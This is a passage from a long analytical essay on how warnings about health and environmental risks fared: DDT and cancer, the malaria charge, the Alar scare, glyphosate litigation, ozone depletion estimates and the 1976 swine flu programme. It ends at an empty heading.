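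Insects' resistance to DDT helped reduce its use before the 1972 ban. The EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists resistance among the reasons annual use had fallen from nearly 80 million pounds to about 13 million by 1971, along with better alternatives, public concern and restrictions since 1969. At the hearing on DDT, witnesses testified that it no longer worked against the boll weevil, one of the main cotton pests.

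Whether DDT causes cancer has been much harder to settle. Manuel (2007), in *DDT and Breast Cancer Revisited*, credits Carson with first suggesting a link to breast cancer, but most later studies found none. Many of those studies were seriously limited because they measured DDE in the blood of middle-aged women, often decades after their heaviest exposure.

In *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women*, Cohn, Wolff and colleagues (2007) measured DDT in blood that Californian women had given between 1959 and 1967, at an average age of 26. They compared 129 women who developed breast cancer before they were 50 with 129 women of the same age who had not. Among those who were under 14 in 1945, when DDT came into wide use, the third of women with the most DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of the third with the least. The study found no such link among the older women.

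Tarone (2008), in *DDT and Breast Cancer*, objected that the fivefold figure appeared only in this younger group, and only after Cohn's team adjusted for a minor ingredient of commercial DDT. More than a third of the women had too little of that ingredient in their blood for the laboratory to measure reliably. Cohn's team had planned the comparison by age in advance, so they did not choose the younger group because of its result. That does not answer Tarone's objection to the adjustment. Tarone also noted that breast cancer risk fell among American women born after 1945, who grew up when DDT use was heavy. Something else could have lowered their risk, but the trend makes it less likely that DDT had a very large effect.

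Researchers later found that daughters whose mothers had been highly exposed to DDT during pregnancy had nearly four times the risk of breast cancer by age 52, according to *Environmental exposures during windows of susceptibility for breast cancer*. This supports the idea that early exposure matters, but the daughters came from the same Californian project, so it is not an independent test. *Exposure to environmental chemicals and cancer risk*, a review of Japanese studies, found no link between breast cancer and ordinary levels of exposure in adulthood, in line with most of the more than 40 studies done elsewhere.

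IARC (2015) classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans", the category it had given the weedkiller glyphosate that March. Its 26 experts found sufficient evidence that DDT causes cancer in animals, but only limited evidence in people, for cancers of the liver, testicles and lymphatic system. They found no overall link between breast cancer and DDT levels in women's blood or fat. The classification describes a hazard rather than a risk, so it does not show how many cancers DDT has caused, or whether it caused any at the levels to which most Americans were exposed in 1962.

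This evidence also doesn't justify Carson's confidence in hindsight, because most of it did not exist when she wrote. Her cancer claim belongs in the bottom row of the table at the start, with the poorly supported warnings, but it is still unclear which column it belongs in.

### Did the ban cause deaths from malaria?

The gravest charge against Carson came decades after her death. In 2007 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that opposes much environmental regulation, blamed her "false alarm" for the suffering of millions of people with malaria on a website it ran. Others have said that the DDT ban killed tens of millions.

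The American order exempted exports and public health uses, including malaria control. The US government and the United Nations had been buying large amounts of American DDT to fight malaria abroad. Exports fell from about 70 million pounds in 1970 to 35 million in 1972, before the ban took effect. In 2001, more than 100 countries signed a treaty to eliminate DDT and other persistent pollutants. *The Pine River Statement*, a review of DDT's effects on health, explains that this treaty also allowed DDT to be used against disease-carrying insects.

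Malaria was also still a major cause of death before DDT was restricted. In 1963, when DDT was still widely available, the President's panel said malaria killed more people worldwide than any other disease. Sri Lanka stopped most of its spraying in 1964 because the disease had nearly disappeared there, and suffered a large epidemic later in the decade. The epidemic is good evidence that spraying had helped, but it came years before the American ban.

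Resistance was another problem. The panel warned in 1963 that malaria mosquitoes could pass resistance to their descendants. *Looking Backward, Looking Forward*, a history of mosquito control, notes that many leaders in the field had cautioned from the beginning against relying too heavily on DDT. Spraying crops can make resistance worse because it also exposes mosquitoes that breed nearby. Ending DDT's use on farms may therefore have helped keep it effective for spraying inside houses, which needs much less of it.

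A narrower version of the charge is more plausible. Few substitutes were as cheap or as effective against malaria as DDT, and the World Health Organization and the US Agency for International Development publicly endorsed spraying DDT indoors in 2006. If aid agencies or health ministries avoided it before then because of its reputation, some people may have died of malaria who could have been saved. To estimate how many, researchers would need to know where this happened, whether the local mosquitoes were still susceptible to DDT, and what the health services used instead.

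## How cancer-risk figures reach the public: Alar and glyphosate

The dispute over DDT was partly about whether it caused cancer in people at all, but in 1989 Americans argued over how many children would get cancer because of Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that Alar would give cancer to about 240 in every million preschoolers. Less than four weeks earlier, the EPA had put the risk to the general population at 45 in a million.

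Alar was the trade name of daminozide, which growers had used since 1968 to keep apples on the tree longer and make them firmer and more evenly coloured. Heating treated apples to make juice or sauce turns some of the daminozide into UDMH, a chemical also used as rocket fuel and apparently a stronger carcinogen. Semple (1996), in *Veggie Libel Meets Free Speech*, counts five studies by 1984 that suggested daminozide caused cancer in laboratory animals. The EPA moved towards a ban, but its scientific advisers judged the studies inadequate for estimating the risk to people. The agency then backed down and told the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run more tests.

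The first results came in in January 1989. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, a contributor's account sympathetic to NRDC, quotes the EPA's acting head, John Moore, on the "inescapable and direct correlation" between UDMH and tumours in mice. On 1 February he announced that the agency would propose a ban, but he let sales continue for another 18 months.

### From tumours in mice to cases per million

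Nobody could have checked either estimate by counting patients. More than 300,000 of every million Americans get cancer at some point in their lives, and no survey could pick out another 45 or 240. Risk assessors multiply two quantities instead:

added lifetime risk = average daily dose over a lifetime × potency

Risk assessors measure the dose in milligrams of the chemical per kilogram of body weight per day. Potency is the added cancer risk for each unit of that dose, and they usually estimate it from animal tests.

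Suppose a child takes in 0.0028 milligrams per kilogram a day for six years and none after that. Over a 70-year life, the average daily dose is 0.0028 × 6 ÷ 70, or 0.00024. If the potency is 1, the added risk is also 0.00024, or 240 in a million. These inputs are illustrative, chosen only to reproduce NRDC's result. Doubling either the dose or the potency doubles the number of predicted cancers.

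Potency is the harder of the two to estimate. *An Unhappy Anniversary* (1999) describes Uniroyal's tests. It is by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), which campaigns against what it considers unfounded health scares. In the tests, 11 of the 52 mice given the top dose of UDMH developed tumours. That dose was 266,000 times the highest estimate of a preschooler's daily intake. ACSH compared the doses in these tests to drinking 19,000 quarts of apple juice a day for life.

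The comparison doesn't show that a glass of juice is harmless, though it makes the test sound absurd. Toxicologists give large doses because they would otherwise need an enormous number of mice to detect a rare effect. They commonly assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. On that assumption, dividing 21 per cent (11 out of 52) by 266,000 gives a risk of about 0.8 in a million.

The EPA's estimate was more than fifty times higher than this crude one. Regulators usually adjust estimates upward to account for the difference in size between mice and people, and for tumours that the mice would have developed if they had lived longer. The second adjustment was especially uncertain here because, according to ACSH, 80 per cent of the male mice died early of poisoning. Regulators also tend to take potency from the upper end of the statistical range, so the true risk may well be lower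 than the published figure, and could be zero.

A British government review in 1989 found no risk to health from Alar or UDMH. ACSH quotes the chairman of the advisory group as saying that his colleagues "don't always make the assumption that the animal data are transferable to man". He disagreed with the EPA about inferring human risk from mouse data, and more precise measurements of apple juice would not have settled that disagreement.

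### Why NRDC's figure was higher

NRDC's report, *Intolerable Risk*, covered 23 pesticides and other farm chemicals in the diets of young children. Moore called it "gravely misleading" and said NRDC had used data that had failed scientific peer review, referring to the older evidence on potency. Bela Toth, a cancer researcher, had reported tumours in mice given UDMH in 1973 and daminozide in 1977, and the EPA's advisers found his studies faulty in 1985. ACSH (2009) notes that Toth used several times the maximum tolerated dose, the most that animals can take without being poisoned. Uniroyal's new results supported Toth's conclusion that UDMH causes tumours in mice, but his studies were still not a good basis for estimating how many tumours a small dose would cause.

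Moore also objected to NRDC's food data, which came from a 1985 government survey of what people ate, while the EPA relied on one from 1977. Preschoolers' daily fruit consumption had risen by 30 per cent between the two. The newer survey was smaller, but it was a reasonable choice for estimating what children ate in 1989. The choice of survey explains little of the gap between the two risk estimates. Dividing NRDC's 240 by 1.3 still leaves about 185, so potency and the treatment of age must account for most of the remaining factor of four.

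NRDC also gave more weight to exposure early in life. Young children eat more fruit relative to their body weight than adults do, and NRDC considered them more susceptible to carcinogens. One biological argument for this is that cells damaged at age three have decades to become a tumour. How much extra weight to give early exposure was a matter of judgement.

The usual comparison of 240 with 45 hides another difference. NRDC estimated the lifetime risk from exposure before the age of six, whereas the EPA's 45 covered exposure throughout life. Semple also reports an EPA estimate for children, 9 in a million from 18 months of exposure, about as long as the agency planned to leave Alar on sale. At the same rate, six years would give 36 in a million, and NRDC's figure is nearly seven times that. (Semple gives the EPA's exposure period as nine months in another sentence, which would halve the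 gap, but 18 months fits the agency's timetable.)

Some newspapers reported a risk of about 1 in 1,000, four times NRDC's main figure. This came from NRDC's estimate of 1 in 1,100 for children who consumed large amounts of apple juice and apple sauce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face ‘Intolerable Risk’ From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989). The table shows all of these estimates on the same scale.

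| Source | Who was exposed | Added cancers per million |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC | Preschoolers on average, before age six | About 240 |
| NRDC | Preschoolers who consumed a lot of apple juice and sauce | About 910 |
| EPA | General population, over a lifetime | 45 |
| EPA | Children, for 18 months | 9 |
| California's agriculture department | Not specified | Less than 0.2 |

The table may also explain why Moore said NRDC's estimates were up to 100 times higher than the EPA's. He may have been comparing 910 with 9, a ratio of about 100. If so, his arithmetic was right, but the comparison was unfair because it set the heaviest consumers over several years against ordinary children over 18 months. HuffPost's contributor treats the remark as a mistake because 250 is only about five times 45.

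### "A is for Apple"

NRDC hired a public relations firm, Fenton Communications, which gave the CBS programme *60 Minutes* the first chance to report the findings. About 40 million people watched the segment on 26 February 1989, the evening before NRDC released its report. The Ninth Circuit's 1995 ruling in a later lawsuit, *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes*, quotes much of the segment. The correspondent, Ed Bradley, began by calling daminozide "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply". Another speaker said the EPA knew daminozide was "going to cause cancer for thousands of children". According to ACSH, the programme showed a skull and crossbones on an apple and film of a children's cancer ward.

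Viewers also heard that one preschooler in 4,000 would develop cancer because of eight pesticides. This was a fair conversion of NRDC's estimate, and the programme correctly said that it was about 250 times the EPA's acceptable level of one in a million. But "will develop" presented the estimate as a prediction, even though the pesticides' potency was uncertain. The images added to the problem by showing children who already had cancer, while NRDC's estimate covered cancers that might appear at any time in a child's life.

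Bradley's opening claim was about potency, but cancer risk also depends on exposure. A potent carcinogen can cause very few cancers if people eat little of it. The claim was doubtful even as a statement about potency, because food contains natural carcinogens and others that form in cooking. Robert Scheuplein, a senior toxicologist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called the claim "total baloney" and said that hundreds of the carcinogens made by cooking were more potent.

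Schools in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and other cities stopped serving apples. NRDC's *All About Alar* cites estimates that apple purchases had dropped by as much as 60 per cent by spring and that growers lost $100 million. ACSH puts the losses at $250 million. Shoppers could not tell treated apples from untreated ones, so growers who had never used Alar also lost money.

NRDC had not advised parents to stop buying apples. Lawrie Mott, one of its scientists, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the report was meant to pressure the government, not to scare parents away from fruit and vegetables. But NRDC's public relations firm had planned for a large response. ACSH quotes the firm's head, David Fenton, as saying the campaign was designed so that money "would flow back to NRDC from the public".

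### The government's reassurance

Federal agencies trying to reassure the public also made claims that were too strong. Moore said food with legal levels of pesticide residues was "safe for people of all ages", although weeks earlier he had announced plans to ban a legal pesticide because of its cancer risk. The EPA also said growers had treated only about 4 per cent of the previous year's apples with Alar.

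On 3 March, Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, announced that it had found Alar in 55 per cent of the raw apples it tested and three-quarters of the apple juice. Its scientists said that the FDA's tests could not detect less than 500 parts per billion. Apples containing less than that could test negative, and officials could wrongly conclude that growers had not used Alar.

After a two-month investigation, the EPA raised its estimate of the share of apples treated with Alar to as much as 15 per cent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical*, the agency published the correction partly because CBS was about to report that 32 per cent of apples contained traces. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Consumers Union tested apples on sale and growers used Alar mainly on red varieties. Still, the EPA's earlier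 estimate was nearly four times too low, and any risk estimate that based the average dose on it would be too low by the same factor.

The apple industry had hired its own public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. One of its advertisements said a person would have to eat a boxcar of treated apples every day to be harmed. This mistakenly treated the dose given to mice as the smallest dose that could hurt anyone. HuffPost's contributor reports that John Rice, of the International Apple Institute, admitted in June that the argument was dishonest, but defended it because the industry was upset about the broadcast.

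That same month Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food in the United States, while still insisting it was safe. The EPA cancelled the food uses in November, before all the evidence was in. EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* shows that the agency still required Uniroyal to submit final reports on three cancer studies of UDMH.

In its final assessment in 1992, the EPA estimated the dietary risk from UDMH to the general population at fifty times an acceptable level, according to the Ninth Circuit's summary. If the acceptable level is one in a million, the estimate was about 50 in a million, barely changed since February 1989 and still well below NRDC's. A later EPA fact sheet used the category for probable human carcinogens, but added that neither daminozide nor UDMH had been shown to cause mutations. The assumption that small doses carry a proportionate risk is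 most convincing for chemicals that damage DNA, so there is more room to doubt it here.

### The growers' lawsuit

In November 1990, eleven Washington State growers sued CBS, NRDC and Fenton Communications on behalf of about 4,700 others. Under the law of product disparagement, they had to prove that the broadcast was false. They pointed out that nobody had studied whether people who ate daminozide got cancer.

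In *Auvil v. CBS 60 Minutes* (1993), Judge Fremming Nielsen of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington found the evidence ambiguous and ruled for CBS. The growers argued that several natural chemicals were more potent than daminozide. But they did not dispute that UDMH ranked among the most carcinogenic synthetic pesticides on the market, and the judge concluded that Bradley's claim "could be true". He acknowledged that the law would protect some false statements that nobody could prove false.

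The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 1995. The judges said that animal tests are a legitimate way to assess cancer risks to people, and that the growers had not challenged the studies themselves. They refused to consider whether the programme as a whole had given a false impression, because Washington law required the growers to disprove particular statements. But an exaggerated warning can mislead viewers through its emphasis and images even if nobody can disprove any sentence in it.

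The courts decided only that the growers had failed to prove NRDC and CBS wrong. Campaigners have read too much into this result. *How ‘Bout Them Apples?* (Wiles, Cook and colleagues, 1999) cites the growers' defeat in a passage arguing that both NRDC and CBS were "right on the science".

Farm and pesticide lobbyists then turned to state legislatures. By 1996, eleven states had passed laws that let growers sue people who disparaged perishable food. Semple argues that these "veggie libel" laws unconstitutionally shift the burden of proof to the speaker, and she thought they might discourage people from raising health concerns at all. Penalizing false alarms also makes it more likely that real risks will go unreported.

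### Baseless scare or sound warning?

ACSH describes the Alar episode as a baseless scare in which activists used results from poisoned mice to frighten parents and raise money, and a useful product disappeared although it had harmed nobody. It cites respected authorities. C. Everett Koop, a paediatric surgeon and former Surgeon General, said in 1992 that Alar "never did pose a health hazard". The American Medical Association said that Alar posed no risk to public health when growers used it as approved. A United Nations panel concluded in 1989 that daminozide did not cause tumours in mice and that UDMH gave no cause for special concern.

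NRDC says that its warning was sound and that industry then discredited it. Gerber, the baby food company, had stopped accepting treated apples by 1986, so concern about Alar predated 1989. The EPA's own estimate of the risk was 45 times what it considered negligible. In 1993 a National Academies committee reported on whether pesticide rules adequately protected infants and children, and found that the existing system did not specifically consider them. Congress unanimously passed stricter rules three years later.

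The 1993 report supports NRDC's general argument about children better than it supports the figure of 240. Regulators could have been neglecting children's diets even if NRDC had badly overestimated the potency of UDMH. ACSH makes a similar mistake in the other direction when it concludes from the weakness of that estimate that Alar was not dangerous to anyone. Koop's word was "hazard", and the animal tests gave good reason to think that UDMH was one. It would have been easier to defend the claim that the risk to each child was very small.

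The EPA's position on 1 February fits the evidence best. Alar had no health benefit for the children who ate it, so even a modest and uncertain cancer risk was a good reason to phase it out. There was no emergency, however. *60 Minutes* was justified in asking why the agency had taken so long, but it made the danger to children sound larger and more certain than the agency's figures indicated.

The popular view came to be that the Alar scare was unfounded. In 1996 the journalist Elliot Negin found about eighty recent articles and reviews that commented on whether Alar had posed a risk, and all but a handful presented the affair as a fuss over nothing. Few of their readers would have learned that the EPA had completed its review and still considered the risk unreasonable.

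### Glyphosate: a category instead of a number

In 2015, IARC classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic", the same category as DDT. The classification identified a hazard and gave no estimate of cancer cases. Even specialist publications can confuse this with a finding about risk. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) cites the classification as part of a debate about glyphosate's "safety", which is a question about risk. It also gives the category as "possibly carcinogenic", which is a weaker IARC group.

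Bayer, the German company that bought Monsanto in 2018, also conflates risk and hazard. It told Retraction Watch that regulators agree glyphosate "can be used safely as directed" (a claim about risk) "and is not carcinogenic" (a claim about hazard).

Regulators have mostly disagreed with IARC. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) lists favourable assessments by agencies in the United States, Canada and Europe, and by a joint panel of the World Health Organization, IARC's parent body. The disagreement arises partly because regulators consider how people are actually exposed. But the EPA has also repeatedly found that glyphosate is "not likely to cause cancer", in the words of a court opinion quoted in The New Lede's *US Supreme Court rules for Monsanto in case over pesticides* (2026). The EPA and IARC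 therefore disagree about the hazard too, so the distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute.

John Durnell, who had used Roundup and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, arguing that the label should have warned him. In 2023 a jury found for him on that claim and awarded him $1.25 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Monsanto Company v. Durnell*. A jury decides one person's case on the evidence that two sets of lawyers choose to present, so a verdict for either side does not show how many other users will get lymphoma.

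### The safety review that Monsanto helped to write

The lawsuits did produce evidence about how Monsanto had reassured the public. In 2000 the scientists Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review concluding that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". It became one of the most cited articles on glyphosate. In 2017 a court case revealed an internal email in which a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing", so that outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way.

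Other researchers went on citing the article for years, often without mentioning the email. In July 2025 Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes, who had studied the article's influence, asked the journal to retract it, and the journal did so that November. The editor, Martin van den Berg, wrote that Monsanto employees appeared to have been unacknowledged co-authors. He also objected that the article relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies to conclude that glyphosate did not cause cancer, although other studies existed. Nestle (2026), a writer on food policy, reproduces another concern from the retraction notice, that the authors might have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto.

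Bayer answered that the article's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. But an acknowledgement of scientific support does not tell readers that the manufacturer's employees wrote parts of the article. Williams's college had said in 2017 that it found no evidence he had broken its rule against ghostwriting.

In July 2026 Borgert and 65 co-signatories called on the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that the editor identified no scientific error, and that the studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so its authors could not have seen them. Later reviewers had access to those studies and reached similar conclusions. They also point out that regulators assess the underlying data and do not depend on an old review article. This last argument is persuasive even though several signatories work for chemical companies, a trade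 association or consultancies, and the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer.

Their defence gives less support to the article's original conclusion. If they had seen only one manufacturer's unpublished studies, they had weak grounds in 2000 for stating publicly that its product posed no health risk. Later research may yet prove them right, but they would still have reached their conclusion without sufficient grounds. Monsanto's hidden role made things worse because readers thought they were getting an outside opinion, whereas a warning from Monsanto's critics would at least have carried the critics' names.

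The EPA has been reassessing glyphosate's risk to human health. A spokesman told The New Lede that the agency had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and that its new assessment, due for public comment in 2026, would not rely on the retracted article (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

### The law in December 2026

The EPA's opinion now matters more than it did when Durnell won his case. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against him in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. Federal law bars states from requiring pesticide labels that differ from the ones the EPA has approved, and the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. According to Axios' *Supreme Court blocks lawsuits over chemical risks* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Monsanto had to sell Roundup with that label, so a Missouri jury could not, in effect,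 demand a different one.

The justices did not divide along the usual political lines. Hjelmaas notes in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the liberal justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan joined the majority. Neil Gorsuch, a conservative, sided with Ketanji Brown Jackson in dissent. NPR's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) quotes Jackson's objection that the ruling "leaves Durnell without a remedy". The U.S. Supreme Court's formal judgment, *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026), reversed the Missouri appeals court and sent the case back.

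The court ruled on who controls the label and did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. The law firm alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) explains that the ruling blocks claims that Roundup lacked a health warning the EPA had judged unnecessary. People can still allege other faults, such as a defective design, although Bayer recently won a trial over claims of that kind.

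On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a nationwide settlement worth up to $7.25 billion over two decades. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports average payments of $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. The settlement covers people who already have non-Hodgkin lymphoma and those diagnosed later. According to *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval* (Martin, 2026), claimants must allege exposure before 17 February 2026, and the approval was still open to appeal as of 1 December.

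Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, so the payment is not an admission. The size of the settlement is poor evidence of whether the chemical causes cancer, since both sides had reasons to avoid more trials. Bayer faced continuing legal costs, and the judge saw a risk that it would seek bankruptcy protection. The patients had lost one of their main arguments in June.

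## When the warned-of harm grew or never came: the ozone layer and the 1976 swine flu

Nobody can identify the people, if any, who got cancer from Alar, so that dispute never reached a clear ending. Two warnings from the 1970s had clear outcomes. Chemists warned that the gas in spray cans would thin the ozone layer, and a decade later British scientists found a loss over Antarctica far larger than anyone had predicted. American health officials warned of a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came.

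### The ozone estimates, 1974–1984

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners because these gases hardly react with anything, but for the same reason they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. In 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

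Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland and Molina had inferred this from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account, they predicted a decline of 7 to 13 per cent over the next century. Rowland called publicly for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978.

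The National Academy of Sciences became the main American body assessing the risk to the ozone layer. Its panels estimated how much ozone would eventually disappear if CFC releases continued at roughly the then-current rate.

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 per cent |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reports that the 1979 panel expected half the loss within 30 years. A British government report said such estimates were of doubtful significance because scientists still understood ozone depletion poorly.

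In its 1982 report, the Academy expected 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer for every 1 per cent of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If cases rise in proportion to the loss, revising the estimated loss from 16.5 to 3 per cent removes more than four-fifths of the predicted cases.

Reason says the predictions "fluctuated wildly", and the point estimates did. But the 1976 panel had also given a range of 2 to 20 per cent, and every later Academy figure in the table falls inside it, so the changes should have been less surprising to anyone who remembered the range.

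### Why the estimates moved

At any moment, most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in compounds that leave ozone alone, such as hydrogen chloride. Hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of a water molecule, sets it free:

OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

A model with too much hydroxyl therefore tends to predict too much ozone loss. In 1977 chemists directly measured a reaction that produces hydroxyl, HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂, and found that it was tens of times faster than they had thought. The faster rate was a major reason for the higher estimate in 1979.

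The next correction went the other way. Hydroxyl also reacts with nitric acid and turns into water:

OH + HNO₃ → H₂O + NO₃

In 1981 two groups showed that this reaction speeds up at low temperatures, and the lower stratosphere is very cold. An appendix to the National Academies' 1982 report identifies it as the main process removing hydroxyl and related molecules below 25 km. A similar reaction with peroxynitric acid also seemed faster than chemists had believed. Both revisions left less hydroxyl to free the chlorine, so the predicted ozone loss fell. Some researchers had already suspected a mistake of this kind, including Richard Turco, who soon afterwards led the nuclear winter study.

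Other gases further complicated the forecast. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. According to a 1985 international assessment, one-dimensional models showed total ozone increasing with some mixtures of rising gases, even though CFC use continued.

### A hole that no model had predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. They had suspected a faulty instrument and checked it before publishing. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA's scientists mapped the data, they found the ozone hole was about as large as the United States.

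The models of the early 1980s mostly included reactions between gases and left out reactions on cloud particles. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex encloses air so cold that thin clouds form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride reacts with chlorine nitrate and gives off chlorine gas. Both compounds normally hold chlorine in a form that doesn't destroy ozone. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into single chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone very quickly. Some two-dimensional models predicted that ozone loss would vary strongly with latitude, but they didn't predict anything like a hole.

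The Academy's panels had spent years correcting the rates of known reactions, while every version of the estimate omitted the process that was doing the worst damage. The 1976 range covered uncertainty about the eventual average loss but did not account for this process, because a modeller cannot easily estimate the effect of a process that nobody has thought of. In 1984, when the hole had already formed, a sceptic could have cited the lowest official estimate yet as a sign that Rowland and Molina had exaggerated.

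### A treaty designed for revision

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then to halve it by the end of the century. The negotiators set the ozone hole aside because scientists had not yet established its cause. Aircraft flying through it that month found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was low, but the results became public only after the signing.

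Halving CFC use would not have been enough for the ozone layer to recover. The treaty's rules for revising its controls mattered more in the long run. From 1990, members had to review the controls at least every four years, using assessments by expert panels. A qualified majority could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits would bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

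The members soon used these powers. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes continuous ozone monitoring as key to this process. It also covers the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, CFC replacements that do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

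The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

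The size of the hole in any single year is a poor guide to this recovery. In 2025 the greatest shortfall of ozone was more than a quarter smaller than the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

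Estimates of when the ozone layer will recover are also still changing. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products, because its members assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these chemicals and space debris could delay full recovery by up to a decade, towards the 2070s. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

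The treaty's members can respond to such findings only if they keep monitoring the atmosphere. At their meeting in November 2026, they discussed new stations for regions with little monitoring, many of them in the Global South, but could not agree on the arrangements.

The Academy's figures for global ozone loss assumed that CFC releases would continue, so nobody can now check them directly. In a simulation published in 2009, Newman and his colleagues instead let production grow by 3 per cent a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065. That is far more than the Academy predicted, partly because of the assumed growth.

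### From one death to 40 million vaccinations

On 4 February 1976 David Lewis, an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey, left his sickbed to join a march, collapsed and died. Laboratories found that he and several other recruits had caught an influenza virus related to one that infects pigs. At least 13 soldiers fell seriously ill, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had been infected.

Virologists had good reasons to worry. They believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. The new virus had spread between people at the camp, and few Americans under 50 had antibodies against it. In the 1957 and 1968 pandemics, most people who were vaccinated got the vaccine too late. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs, which took months, so they had to start in the spring to have enough by the autumn.

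All this showed that the virus was a hazard, but not how likely it was to spread beyond the camp or how many people it would kill if it did. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote in March of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter, but gave no probability.

The claim became stronger as it moved up through the government. David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, wrote to the White House budget director: "The projections are that this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976." No model had produced that number. It seems to be the 1918 death toll, doubled because the population had roughly doubled, which makes it a scenario presented as a prediction.

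On 24 March President Gerald Ford met experts including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines. He then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the programme stalled until August, when an unexplained pneumonia killed about 30 people after a veterans' convention in Philadelphia. The CDC soon ruled out swine flu, but the scare helped pass a law under which the government accepted liability.

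Vaccinations began on 1 October. By then the Southern Hemisphere had gone through winter without a swine flu outbreak, and nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million people, about a fifth of the US population, were vaccinated in the next ten weeks.

In November doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome in vaccinated people. In this illness the immune system attacks the nerves, causing weakness and sometimes paralysis. Most patients recover, but some die. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Investigators later counted 1,098 cases in the United States over four months, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. After allowing for the cases that would have occurred anyway, they estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 400 in all.

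### What the inquiry found

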